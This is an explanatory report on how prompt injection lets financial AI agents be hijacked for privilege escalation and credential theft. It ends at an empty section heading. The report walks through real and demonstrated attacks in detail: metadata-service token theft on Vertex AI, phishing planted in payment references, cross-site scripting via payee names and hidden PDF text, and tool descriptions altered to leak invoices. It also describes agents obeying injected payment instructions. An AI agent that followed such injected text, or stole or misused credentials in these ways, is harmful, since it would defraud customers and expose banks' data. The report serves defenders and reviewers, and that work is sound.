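# Privilege escalation and credential theft through prompt injection in financial AI agents

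## Financial agents, prompt injection and borrowed authority

A financial AI agent is a program in which a language model acts on accounts through tools, the software functions that read a balance or send a payment. Banks run such agents for customers and staff, and some customers use their own. The model chooses each action based on text it reads, some of which outsiders write, such as the reference on a transfer, a merchant's invoice or an email from a stranger. Prompt injection is text from any source that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

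An injection mostly produces a bad answer when its target is a chatbot that only answers questions, but it can make an agent send a payment. Injecting an agent can also lead to privilege escalation, which means gaining powers one is not authorized to have, or to the theft of credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a computer system.

### How an agent works

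An agent runs in a loop. The program sends the model a block of text that holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model responds with a tool call, a request to run one function with stated values, such as adding a payee with a given account number. Ordinary software runs the function and appends the result to the block. The model then reads the longer block and produces the next call, or a message to the user. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

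aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

where aₜ is the action at step t, f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is memory that persists between sessions, including the developer's instructions. The sign ~ means that the action is a sample, so the same inputs can give a different action on another run. Anyone who can write into p, Tr or M has some influence over what happens next.

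An invented bank servicing agent, called "the example agent" from here on, can read transactions, read messages and documents, add a payee, change a contact email and issue a refund. It serves one logged-in customer per session, but all its tool calls run under a single service account (an identity belonging to software rather than a person) that can reach 2,000,000 customer records. This authority is an inherited permission, which an agent has because of where it runs or whose login it uses, whether or not the task needs it.

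Suppose a customer asks why a shop charged her twice. On the first turn, the model calls the tool that reads transactions, and the tool returns a list of dates, amounts and payment references. On the second turn, the model finds the duplicate and calls the refund tool. By then, the payment references, which other people wrote, are in the same block of text as the customer's question.

### Why instructions and data run together

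In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the visitor's input separately, so the database engine never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, regardless of who wrote each part.

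Agent software combines text from many sources into one stream, and the model has no built-in, verifiable record of where a sentence came from or what priority it has. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*.

Developers try to restore the boundary between instructions and data by training models to give the developer's instructions priority, marking outside content as data, or running detectors over it. David C accepts that some of this lowers an attacker's chances, but he is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording. Researchers measure the effect as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach their goal, though studies differ in what they count as success. None of these methods gives the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. David C thinks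 it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully close the hole, but he bases this on how the models are built, not on measurements. The survey by Xu and colleagues appears to rely on his post for the same conclusion, so the two should not count as independent judgements.

His practical advice does not depend on the forecast being right. A designer should assume that an injection can do anything an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and should put the main protection in ordinary software that limits those tools. If the organization cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

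### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is direct if the attacker types it to the agent. In Siu and colleagues' example, a customer tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain a confidential pricing algorithm. The customer is who he claims to be, but his request conflicts with higher-ranking rules. The same request from an internal auditor might be proper.

An attacker can plant an indirect injection in data that the agent reads, without access to the agent. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* quotes a hypothetical case from the NCSC in which a bank offers account holders an assistant, and an attacker sends one of them a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference. The assistant would read that reference as part of its normal work.

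Outside data also contains instructions that an agent ought to follow, such as the due date on an invoice or the oven temperature in a recipe. Siu and colleagues therefore call something indirect injection only if at least one source of the instructions that the agent followed is unauthenticated and the action does not serve the user's task. An email that causes a summarizing agent to send customer data to a stranger meets both conditions, while the oven temperature meets only the first.

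This definition is hard to apply to payments. A customer might ask an agent to pay an invoice on which a thief has replaced the account number. She asked for the invoice to be paid, so on a coarse reading the payment serves her task and no injection has taken place. Siu and colleagues run into the same difficulty. In one passage they treat a recipe website's choice of payment card as a violation although the purchase serves the task, yet the purchase would pass the source test in their combined formula. A bank does better to judge the account and amount in the call as well as the kind of action. Even then, applying the definition requires establishing which text caused an action and whether the action served the task. Siu and colleagues treat both determinations as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate.

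### The confused deputy

Privilege escalation takes two forms. In vertical escalation, a person gains the powers of a higher-ranked user, as when a customer obtains a refund that only a supervisor may approve. In horizontal escalation, a person gains the powers of another user of the same rank, which for a bank customer includes every other customer. One customer might read another's transactions, for example.

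In either form, the attacker can succeed without breaking access controls by exploiting a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone induces to use it for a person who lacks it. The term comes from a story that Hardy described as "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The computing company Tymshare had a compiler with permission to write to files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

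Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to specify which it was using for each file. Checks on file names would have broken legitimate uses. A new command that let a program choose between its two authorities helped until some programs needed more than two. The rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, and the billing file's name alone would not open it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, and formally defined what it takes for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

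For agents, Siu and colleagues state the condition in terms of a set of permissions R. A pair (x, y) belongs to R if x may access or influence y. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for an authenticated user and

(user, target) ∉ R while (agent, target) ∈ R.

An agent with access to a resource can retrieve it for a user who isn't allowed to access it. For example, an employee who can't query the personnel database can get everyone's salaries by asking an agent that can.

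In a session with the example agent, the customer is allowed to see one record, while the service account can reach 2,000,000. The two permission statements therefore hold for the other 1,999,999 records before anyone types anything. Only the access itself is missing, and a single tool call with the wrong customer number would provide it.

Whether the condition works depends heavily on how a bank writes R. For example, a customer may not post a refund to her own account, but the agent's job is to post it for her, so the condition, read literally, would flag every proper refund. The bank has to write a narrower permission, such as "this customer may have this refund for this charge today". Per-call authorization checks each tool call and its values against a permission that specific, outside the model.

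The condition also misses a case. Suppose a stranger's payment reference leads the example agent to add the stranger as a payee on the customer's account. The customer may add payees to her own account, so the pair (user, target) belongs to R and the event does not count as a confused deputy under the formula, although Siu and colleagues would catch it as an indirect injection. The stranger is the one who lacks authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as a variant of Hardy's problem in which untrusted content, arriving through a tool, borrows the human user's authority. The writer of the instruction then takes the user's place in the formula.

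The two cases need different remedies. If the bank restricted the service account to one customer per session, the other 1,999,999 customers would no longer be exposed, but the stranger could still get himself added as a payee. For the stranger's case, David C cites a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule is sound, but applied strictly, it would greatly limit a servicing agent. The example agent would lose its power to issue refunds as soon as it read a list of transactions, because other people write the references.

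### Credentials

Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may take the requested action. A valid credential provides only authentication. The distinction matters more with agents, because the model that chooses the action, the user who asked for it, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can all be different parties.

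The main kinds of credential differ in how long they last and how much they open:

- A password is a secret that a person types, and it usually opens everything that person can do.
- A session cookie is a piece of data that a website gives a browser after login. It stands in for the password until it expires.
- An API key identifies one program to another, often until someone revokes it.
- An access token is usually short-lived and often limited to named permissions.

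Session cookies, most API keys and many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An attacker who uses the example agent as a confused deputy has only its five powers, and only while it is running. If he steals a bearer token instead, he can work from his own machine after the session has closed, until the token expires or the bank revokes it. He can also use everything the token gives access to, including functions that the agent never had as tools. If that includes a second system, he can continue the attack from there, which security staff call lateral movement.

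### Four deployments

Financial agents fall into four groups according to whose authority they spend.

| Deployment | Who gives it tasks | Authority it typically uses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's customer assistant | The account holder | A service account of the bank |
| Bank's internal agent | An employee | The employee's login or a service account |
| Customer's own agent | The customer, through an outside company's product | The customer's login, or a limited token from the bank |
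| Wallet or trading agent | The owner, perhaps only once, as a standing goal | A signing key or an API key that can move funds |

The example agent is a customer assistant. Figures on the use of such agents in late 2026 are patchy, and several come from firms that sell the technology. *41% of BFSI Organisations Have AI Pilots That Have Never Reached Production* (Ciklum and boost.ai, 2026) reported a survey of customer-service decision-makers in European banking, financial services and insurance. Only 4% of the organizations had a fully agentic, integrated service, and 41% had pilots but nothing in full production.

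Internal agents seem more common, at least as trials. A 2026 PYMNTS article that draws on Reuters is headlined *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity*. Cognizant's *Scaling AI in banking* cites University of Cambridge research in which 52% of financial institutions were "actively adopting" agentic AI, a phrase that could mean many things. But in a Boston Consulting Group study of 26 systemically important banks, reported in Börsianer's *Banken* (2026), agents made up no more than a tenth of all AI applications at 88% of the banks. Shinde's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026) reports a vendor's survey of 40 executives in India, which found AI of every kind concentrated in low-stakes tasks that people can review.

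McKinsey found that 23% of about 46,000 consumers surveyed in 13 countries used generative AI for banking-related tasks, and 74% of those relied on platforms such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to ANI's *AI could reshape banking economics as early adopters see nearly 3x returns*. That is about 17% of everyone surveyed, but people can ask a chatbot about a mortgage without letting it log in to their accounts. In October 2026, however, major American banks were finding customers' agents inside accounts, many of them using passwords the customers had shared, CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy*. The chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab said it was blocking attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, not counting any agents it failed to recognize, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already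 Inside Bank Accounts*.

Some products already let agents move funds themselves, but there is less data on their use. The Paypers' *Prometeo’s Agentic Banking solution now available* announced a service in Mexico, Peru and Brazil through which agents can make payments and manage a company's cash. The notice gives no number of users.

An attacker can hijack an agent in any of these groups, because each acts with authority that belongs to someone else. Criminals also run their own agents, in which case the bank faces an ordinary intruder with faster tools rather than its own software turned against it. In October 2026 the security firm Straiker described such a campaign. According to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026), a group used commercial AI models to coordinate attacks on more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The figure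 counts targets, not confirmed breaches, and Business Today noted that nobody had independently verified Straiker's findings across all of them.

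## Listing the permissions an agent inherits

A developer's instructions describe an agent's job but rarely list everything it can do. The example agent's instructions might cover refunds and payees but omit the 2,000,000 customer records that its service account can reach. A reviewer therefore has to examine the software and its accounts, recording where each permission comes from, what it allows and whether the task requires it. The last check applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program has only the permissions its task requires.

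### Tools and the account behind them

The reviewer should start with the tool list, taken from the running system because some agents find new tools as they work, and should read each tool's code as well as its description. How much access a tool grants depends heavily on which values the model may choose. A tool that reads transactions only for the logged-in customer grants far less than one that accepts any customer number. A tool that runs code can do whatever the machine and account underneath it allow, so a single entry in the list may grant hundreds of permissions. The reviewer should also check the programs that supply tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a finding by Bühler and colleagues that servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, frequently run with broad access to the host machine.

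Most tools act through a service account. Google Cloud explains in *Managing access for deployed agents* that an agent running under a service account on its platform can reach everything the account can. Veza, which sells software for mapping permissions, advises customers to look at the account because the agent has no permissions of its own.

The reviewer needs to know which account that is. Google's platform records it for each deployed agent in a field called the effective identity, but developers do not always know where to look. In a Google forum thread, *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a developer with a running agent asked how to check which identity it was using and was advised in the first reply to contact support. The reviewer should also find out which other agents use the account, because a permission one team adds for its own agent applies to every agent on the account.

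### Roles that nobody at the bank chose

A role is a named bundle of permissions. Cloud providers grant some roles automatically so that their services work as soon as a customer switches them on. Google does this through service agents, which are service accounts that Google creates and manages. According to Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, an older Chinese-language guide to access control, a deployed resource has an identity separate from its creator's. The guide also says that a service agent's permissions may include read access to all the stored files in a project (the container in which a customer groups its cloud resources) and to all the project's data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A developer could therefore deploy an agent that can read files the developer isn't allowed to open.

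Google's console has a page that lists roles by account. The reviewer has to tick a box to see the roles Google granted, as Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* explains. The list for one project can still be incomplete, because an administrator can grant an account access to a single resource or to data in a different project. An administrator can also grant a role to every agent in a project or organization at once, and a search for the agent's name would miss that role.

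A role's name is a poor guide to what the role allows. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that ready-made roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs, and recommends custom roles. The inventory should therefore list individual permissions, not just role names.

### Credentials, memory and other agents

A program in the cloud has to prove which account it is using. Developers once stored a key on the machine for this. Cloud providers now run a metadata service, an internal address where a program can request a short-lived access token for the account attached to its machine. According to Google's guide to its Agent Development Kit (ADK), agents hosted on Google Cloud get their credentials automatically, while those hosted elsewhere need a key file. But any code on the machine can usually make the same request. For each machine, the reviewer should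 record the attached account, what its token permits and whether the token works from anywhere else.

Other credentials, which may include a payment processor key, are stored in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts, and in files the host provides. The deployment configuration shows both, though it may contain only a reference to a separate secret store. Google's store works at project level, and several agents can share a secret, so the reviewer should check which secrets the account can open as well as those the agent's code uses.

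Open sessions are easier to overlook because they don't appear in the agent's configuration. An internal agent that works in an employee's browser inherits access to every site where the employee is logged in, including sites unrelated to its task. An employee may also have consented months ago to let the agent read a mailbox. The bank can find these sessions and consents in its login system.

Stored memory holds what earlier users told the agent, which at a bank can include account details. The reviewer should check whose conversations the agent can retrieve and whether it can change them. An agent that can write to memory shared by several customers has some influence over sessions it is not serving.

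Finally, an agent may be able to call other agents. Surapani and colleagues point out that these can have separate memories and credentials of their own. In a well-designed system authority shrinks, or at least does not grow, each time one agent delegates to another. A reviewer who cannot confirm that should assume the worst case:

A(a) = H(a) ∪ A(b₁) ∪ … ∪ A(bₙ)

Here A(a) is everything agent a can bring about, H(a) is the authority it holds directly, and b₁ to bₙ are the agents it can call. If the example agent could pass questions to a card agent that can order replacement cards, its inventory would include ordering cards, although none of its own tools can do this. The formula gives an upper limit, because the card agent might refuse.

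### The Vertex AI studies

Unit 42's *Double Agents* traced what one of these default accounts could access. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI agents, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings in March. The researchers built an agent with ADK and deployed it on Google's hosting service for agents, Vertex AI Agent Engine (now called Agent Runtime). They wrote a tool for the agent that requested credentials from the metadata service and returned them. Google had attached its default service agent, so any call to the researchers' agent returned that account's access token.

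The researchers then used the token outside the agent to access the customer's project directly. They could list and read the contents of every storage bucket (a container for files) in the project. If a bank had kept scanned passports in one of them, anyone with the token could have read them, regardless of the agent's purpose.

The token also gave access to parts of Google's own infrastructure. The researchers used it to download the software images behind Agent Engine from private repositories closed to ordinary customer accounts, and to find the names of other restricted images. They also read deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent. One file named another restricted bucket, which they tried to open but lacked permission to access. Some of the agent's code was in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when loaded. Unit 42 warned that an attacker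 who altered such a file might gain lasting control of the agent, but did not test this.

A Google token is subject to two limits. Its scopes determine which services it can address, and the account's permissions determine what it may do there, so

usable access = scopes ∩ permissions.

The token's scopes covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive in Google Workspace. By default, Google had not granted the permissions needed to use them. Unit 42 accepted that this was an effective barrier but objected that the scopes were broad and that customers could not edit them. Only the missing permissions prevented the token from being used to read an employee's email, and an administrator could later grant them for an unrelated reason.

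The study shows what access malicious code gets when it runs in an agent on the default account. It does not show that prompt injection can take over an agent on Vertex AI, because the researchers wrote and deployed the malicious tool themselves. To get the same token by injection, an attacker would need an agent with a tool that could reach the metadata service, such as one that runs arbitrary code. The example agent's five tools would not allow this unless one had a flaw. Unit 42 emphasizes a different risk, that a developer might deploy a ready-made agent containing malware, but it describes no case of this on Vertex AI.

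In *Double Agent*, a post written two months earlier for the security firm XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) obtained the same account's token, starting instead as a user with few permissions. A user allowed to update an agent could put their own code into one of its tools. The user needed no storage permissions, because Agent Engine would load the code from a public bucket in anyone's account. The next time someone used the tool, the code ran and could request the service agent's token.

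That token gave access to all chat sessions and stored memories in the project, as well as the storage buckets. The permissions Shparaga and Hasson list also allow changes to the sessions and memories, so an intruder could have altered what an agent would later read about a customer. For storage, they list only read permissions.

Their other finding concerned Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads machine-learning work over a cluster of computers. A user with the read-only Viewer role could follow a link in Google's console to a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine. The token available there could read and write storage and BigQuery data. The account's role also included permission to issue tokens for other service accounts, but the token lacked the scope to do so. Unit 42 had found the reverse, broad scopes without the matching permissions, so a reviewer needs to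 check both to judge what a token can do.

### Google's response and what has changed

Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team. Google's position is defensible for agents, because anyone who can change an agent's code will usually gain the agent's powers, and customers can restrict who has permission to change it. The position is much harder to defend for Ray, because an administrator who assigns a role called Viewer is unlikely to expect it to give control of a machine.

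After Unit 42's report, Google also revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and changed the ADK deployment process, so the researchers' published method may no longer work. It assured the researchers that the service agent could not alter the production images. Altering them would have put other customers at risk. Google's main advice was to "bring your own service account", which means replacing the default account with one that has only the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 does not report that Google removed the storage permissions from the default role, so a bank that still uses the default should check the role's current permissions.

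Google now offers a narrower option, Agent Identity, which gives each agent its own identity. It became generally available in July 2026, according to *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026). By default, such an agent can call models, write logs and use its own sessions and memories. Those sessions presumably still include the sessions of every customer it has served.

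Google also ties the tokens to a certificate so that they work only from the agent's intended environment, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. This should prevent an attacker from using a token outside the agent, as Unit 42 did, although hostile code inside the environment could still use one. Customers can turn the protection off with an environment variable, which Google strongly discourages, so a reviewer should check for that setting. Administrators can also limit which resources an agent may reach, and the limit holds even if someone later gives the agent a broader role.

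But a bank has to opt in to all this. Although Google recommends Agent Identity, an agent runs under the shared service agent unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to Google Cloud's setup instructions.

### One record or 2,000,000

A session with the example agent needs one customer's record, but the service account can access 2,000,000, so 1,999,999 are excess. Giving the agent its own identity would not change this figure, because any customer might log in next and the agent would need access to all of their records. Google's notes on *AI Agent Authenticator*, a Google Cloud tool for passing a user's authority to an agent, describe the same problem, that an assistant acts on behalf of a user but an account of its own does not reflect that.

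The bank has to tie access to the logged-in customer. The tool's code could insert the customer number from the session, so the model can't choose another. Or the bank could issue each session a token that the records system accepts only for that customer.

| Arrangement | Records within reach of the agent's tools | Records within reach of its credential |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account, model supplies the customer number | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
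| Shared service account, tool code supplies the customer number | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| Token limited to the session's customer | 1 | 1 |

Fixing the number in the tool's code takes little work and stops a manipulated model from requesting someone else's record. It doesn't protect against a stolen credential, because the service account keeps the same permissions. The session token covers both cases, provided that the agent's machine can't access the old account through its metadata service or a forgotten file. Even then, an attacker who controlled a machine serving 40 customers at once could use its 40 tokens to reach their records, along with the records of anyone who logged in while the attacker had control.

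Counting records also leaves out what the agent can do to them. With five tools and 2,000,000 records, the example agent has 10,000,000 combinations of tool and record. Helping the customer with the duplicate charge requires two, one to read her transactions and one to issue a refund on her account. Limiting the agent to her record cuts the total to five, and withholding the other three tools from the session would cut it to two. However, the bank can't always predict which tools a conversation will need, and even the right tool can post a refund for the wrong amount. Preventing that requires checking the individual action.

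### Why broad defaults persist

A cloud provider doesn't know which files a customer's agent will need. If it grants too few permissions, the agent fails on the first day and the developer complains, but excess permissions often cause no visible fault for years. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, another contributor suggested granting the missing permission to the shared service agent, which would probably have fixed the problem but also given the permission to every other agent on the account. Sometimes developers had no alternative. In another thread, *Credential error during agent builder deployment*, someone told a developer that Google did not then allow a different service account for deploying agents.

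Customers can now supply their own account. Under Google Cloud's setup instructions, a developer creates the account, grants it a basic platform role and whatever else the agent's code requires, obtains permission to use the account, and names it when deploying. If the account belongs to a different project, the organization must also not enforce a policy that blocks the use of accounts across projects, and must let Google's platform agent issue tokens for the account. Narrowing the agent's permissions then means loosening another control, which a bank can avoid by creating the account in the agent's own project.

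Another inexpensive measure is to keep agents in a project with no customer files. The default permissions Unit 42 used covered the customer's whole project, so they would have exposed little in a project without such files. The bank would then grant the agent access to specific data outside the project as needed.

Upkeep is the larger burden. Each agent needs an owner who knows its task and updates its permissions when the task changes. An administrator can use logs to find and remove permissions the agent hasn't used in the past month, but a month of logs will miss a job that runs at the end of the tax year. Excess permissions may never be noticed because they don't cause outages the way missing ones do.

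Session tokens require a records system that can accept and check them, which older banking systems may not be able to do. A rule of one customer per session is also too simple for joint accounts and for companies where several people can sign. A customer who has sent money to the wrong person at the same bank might need the agent to find out whether that person's account is still open, which a token for her record alone would not allow. The bank could build a separate service that answers only that question, or pass the case to an employee, but either would be harder than giving every session access to all two million records.

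## Finding where an attacker's text reaches the agent

After listing what the agent can do, the reviewer has to trace each part of the model's context, the text it reads before choosing an action, back to whoever wrote it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences against injection, places the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads, and treats everything the agent's tools return as untrusted.

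### Tracing each field to its author

To find the fields an attacker can write to, a reviewer can run ordinary sessions on a test system and save everything the model receives, including tool results that customers never see. The reviewer then traces each piece of text to the field it came from and works out who can write to that field by any route. To check the answer, the reviewer can write a distinctive, harmless phrase into the field from an outside account and look for it in the text saved from a later session.

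The person who enters text often didn't write it. For example, a customer may copy a payee's name from an invoice, so the invoice's sender chose the name. An employee may paste a stranger's email into a support ticket. If an agent then summarizes the ticket in its stored memory, the stranger's words can reappear weeks later in a field that only the agent can write to.

| Field | Who can write it | What it costs them | Deployments likely to read it |
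|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | Anyone who can pay into the account | About a cent, plus the account number | Customer assistant, internal agent, customer's own agent |
| Payee name | The customer, often copying from someone else's document | Getting a document to the customer | Customer assistant, customer's own agent |
| Invoice or other upload | A supplier, or someone posing as one | A plausible document | Customer assistant, internal agent, customer's own agent |
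| Email or support ticket | Anyone who has the address or can open a ticket | Almost nothing | Internal agent, customer's own agent |
| Web page | The site's owner, and visitors if the site takes comments | A comment, or a site that ranks well in searches | Customer's own agent, wallet or trading agent |
| Tool description | The tool's developer, or an intruder in the developer's systems | Building or taking over a tool that someone has approved | Any agent with outside tools |
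| Another agent's message | Anyone whose text the other agent reads | As little as a public post | Any agent linked to others |

The cheapest route isn't always the most dangerous. Sending one cent to each of the 2,000,000 customers of the example agent's bank would cost €20,000, but the attacker would need their account numbers, and the bank might well notice the burst of transfers. Changing a tool's description is harder, but the new text reaches every session that loads the tool. A support ticket may reach only one employee's agent, but that agent may have far more authority than a customer's.

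### A transfer of a few cents

Blue41, a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents, tested an assistant in the app of an unnamed European bank. The assistant answered customers' questions by retrieving records, including transactions, and passing them to a language model. Blue41 sent a transfer of €0.01 or €0.02 (its write-up gives both figures) to a customer's account, with an injection in the description field.

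The attacker did not need to do anything else. When the customer asked a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the attacker's description along with the rest. Its reply included a false request to log in again, presented as coming from the bank.

This was phishing, a fake message meant to make someone give up credentials or other secrets. Many customers know to distrust such a request in an email, but this one appeared in the bank's own app and could refer to real transactions. The attack didn't require an assistant that could move money, so a bank can't ignore injection just because its assistant only reads data. An assistant with tools, such as the example agent, would be exposed to more than phishing.

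Blue41 describes a controlled demonstration, reports no real victims, and doesn't say how often the attack worked. But one success in a real bank's product shows that the route existed.

The bank had guardrails, which are checks meant to block harmful input or output. Blue41 says they failed because the description looked like ordinary transaction data on its own. It contained none of the phrases typical of prompt injection, and it became harmful only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and wrote a reply.

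One remedy is to keep the field away from the model. Blue41 advises leaving out transaction descriptions unless the customer's question requires them. When a customer asks the example agent why a shop charged her twice, dates, amounts and merchants' names may be enough to find the duplicate. If she wants to see the references, the app can display them from the database without passing them through the model.

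Some questions depend on the payment reference, such as which transfer paid for a birthday present. An ordinary search function could compare the customer's words with the references and return only the matching transaction numbers. It would find fewer matches than a language model would, because the sender may have used different words. The bank therefore has to decide which questions justify letting the model read a stranger's text.

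The bank can also use software to remove links to unapproved addresses from the assistant's replies before the customer sees them. It can ask for passwords only on the app's own login screen, so that the assistant never has a reason to request one. These measures make phishing harder, but a false message without a link could still persuade a customer to call an attacker's phone number.

Blue41 and the bank discussed limiting the fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links and monitoring the assistant for unusual replies. Blue41 says they confirmed together that the bank's changes had resolved the problem, but it doesn't say which measures the bank adopted. Its case for monitoring is reasonable, since a hijacked assistant may suddenly start adding outside links. However, Blue41 sells a monitoring product, and a customer may read a reply before the monitor flags it.

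### Code in a payee's name

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an attack on a business bank's assistant, which could read customer data and add payees. The researchers, who were customers of the bank, asked the assistant to add a payee whose name contained web code. When the assistant repeated the name in its reply, the browser treated the name as part of the page and ran the code. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a long-known flaw in which a trusted website runs an outsider's code.

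The researchers ran their first code within two minutes of starting to use the chatbot. A safeguard blocked one well-known form of the attack, but a less common form got through. They then wrote a payee name that loaded a larger program from their own server. The program sent a request to the bank's systems as the logged-in customer, retrieved the customer's email address and sent it to an external server.

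Code running in a customer's session can make any request the session allows, even if the assistant has no tool for it. The researchers stopped at the email address. They thought the only remaining barrier to emptying the account was multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, but they don't report testing it.

So far, the attack required the customer to type the malicious name herself, which few customers would do. The researchers looked for fields an outsider could write to. They put the code and instructions into a PDF invoice as white text on a white background. When a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee from it, the code ran and took over the session. The hidden instructions also steered the assistant towards repeating the payee's full name. The bank's safeguards were more likely to block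 a blunt command to do this than a request that suited the task.

The researchers then tried payment references. European SEPA transfers limit a reference to 140 characters and don't allow the angle brackets that web code normally needs, which would make this attack very unlikely to work on an ordinary web page. But a language model can rewrite what it reads, so the researchers split the code between two one-cent transfers, replaced the forbidden characters and relied on the model to restore them. A bank therefore can't count on a field's character limits to block an attack once a model processes the field.

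The code ran in the payment-reference demonstration, but the researchers had repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do. They did this because they were using live banking systems and didn't want to send many suspicious transfers. They thought that everything might fit into one reference, but they didn't show an attack by reference alone. The invoice attack worked with an ordinary request from the customer.

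The main remedy is to display the assistant's output as plain text. The app replaces characters that have a special meaning in web code with harmless equivalents, so the browser shows the code instead of running it. Before the fix, only some replies arrived in this safe form, which suggests that the protection depended partly on what the model wrote. Ordinary software should make these replacements in every reply after the model has finished.

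The bank also lacked a content security policy, which limits where the browser may load a page's code from. A strict policy could have stopped the researchers' program from loading even though the reply contained active code. An app that needs bold text or tables can allow a few types of formatting and convert everything else to plain text.

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank acknowledged the report on the afternoon of 15 July and announced a fix about two and a half hours later. In a quick retest, replies seemed always to arrive in the safe form. Outsiders could exploit the flaw because they could supply a payee's name through an invoice. The bank had at first classified the flaw as affecting only the user's own session, which would have been correct if only customers could supply that name.

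The same plain-text rule should cover every screen that shows the assistant's output. During the tests, the bank's system automatically forwarded one conversation to a human support agent. If the support software had also run the code, an attacker could have acted within an employee's session, which would be vertical privilege escalation. The researchers didn't test this.

### Web pages, tools and other agents

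A bank can decide which fields its own assistant reads, but it has little control over the web pages that a customer's agent visits. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post by Sewani for the security firm Forcepoint, describes instructions aimed at AI systems on ten live sites. On one site the instructions were to pay $5,000 through PayPal, and on another they were to direct donations to a payment link. Two other sites included requests for harmless nonsense, such as a poem about corn. Sewani concludes that attackers are using the technique, but doesn't show that any agent obeyed or that any money was stolen. Forcepoint found the pages by searching for well-known phrases, which would miss text written to blend in, such as Blue41's.

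An attacker can plant text in forums and comment sections on sites they don't own. Google included such pages when it looked for injections in a collection of 2–3 billion crawled pages per month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

The security firm Zscaler found two campaigns, a payment scam and an imitation of a cryptocurrency platform. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. The payment scam posed as software documentation and asked for 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. SC Media reported that the attacker's wallet had received some payments but none of that amount, so there is no sign that an agent paid. A Zscaler director suspected that the attackers chose a small sum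 to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits.

In *Prompt Injection*, an article for the German banking association, Dang warns consumers that hidden text can make an AI system recommend a fake website or ask for personal information. A customer's own agent could therefore show her much the same message as in Blue41's test, even if the bank's software has no flaw.

Tool descriptions are easier for a bank to control. A model reads them to learn what each tool does and when to call it, so they act as instructions even when nobody is attacking. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a finance team whose agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. The team approves the service without a separate security review. Someone later edits the tool's description, but not its name or visible summary, to tell the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices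 to each request.

An analyst then asks the agent a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary to the service, which forwards it to the attacker and returns a normal-looking answer. The agent has permission for every step. The Hacker News notes that Microsoft built the example to show a pattern and wasn't reporting a named victim.

Microsoft advises customers to review a changed tool description as carefully as a change to the agent's main instructions. A bank can enforce this by storing the approved description and refusing to load the tool if the text differs. Reviewers will have to approve even typo corrections, which is a small burden for a tool that handles invoices. The bank can also reject any call that contains a value the approved description doesn't specify, such as the invoice summary.

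An agent should trust another agent's message no more than the least trusted text the other agent reads. In one case, an attacker's post on X led two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000–$200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

### What input filters catch and miss

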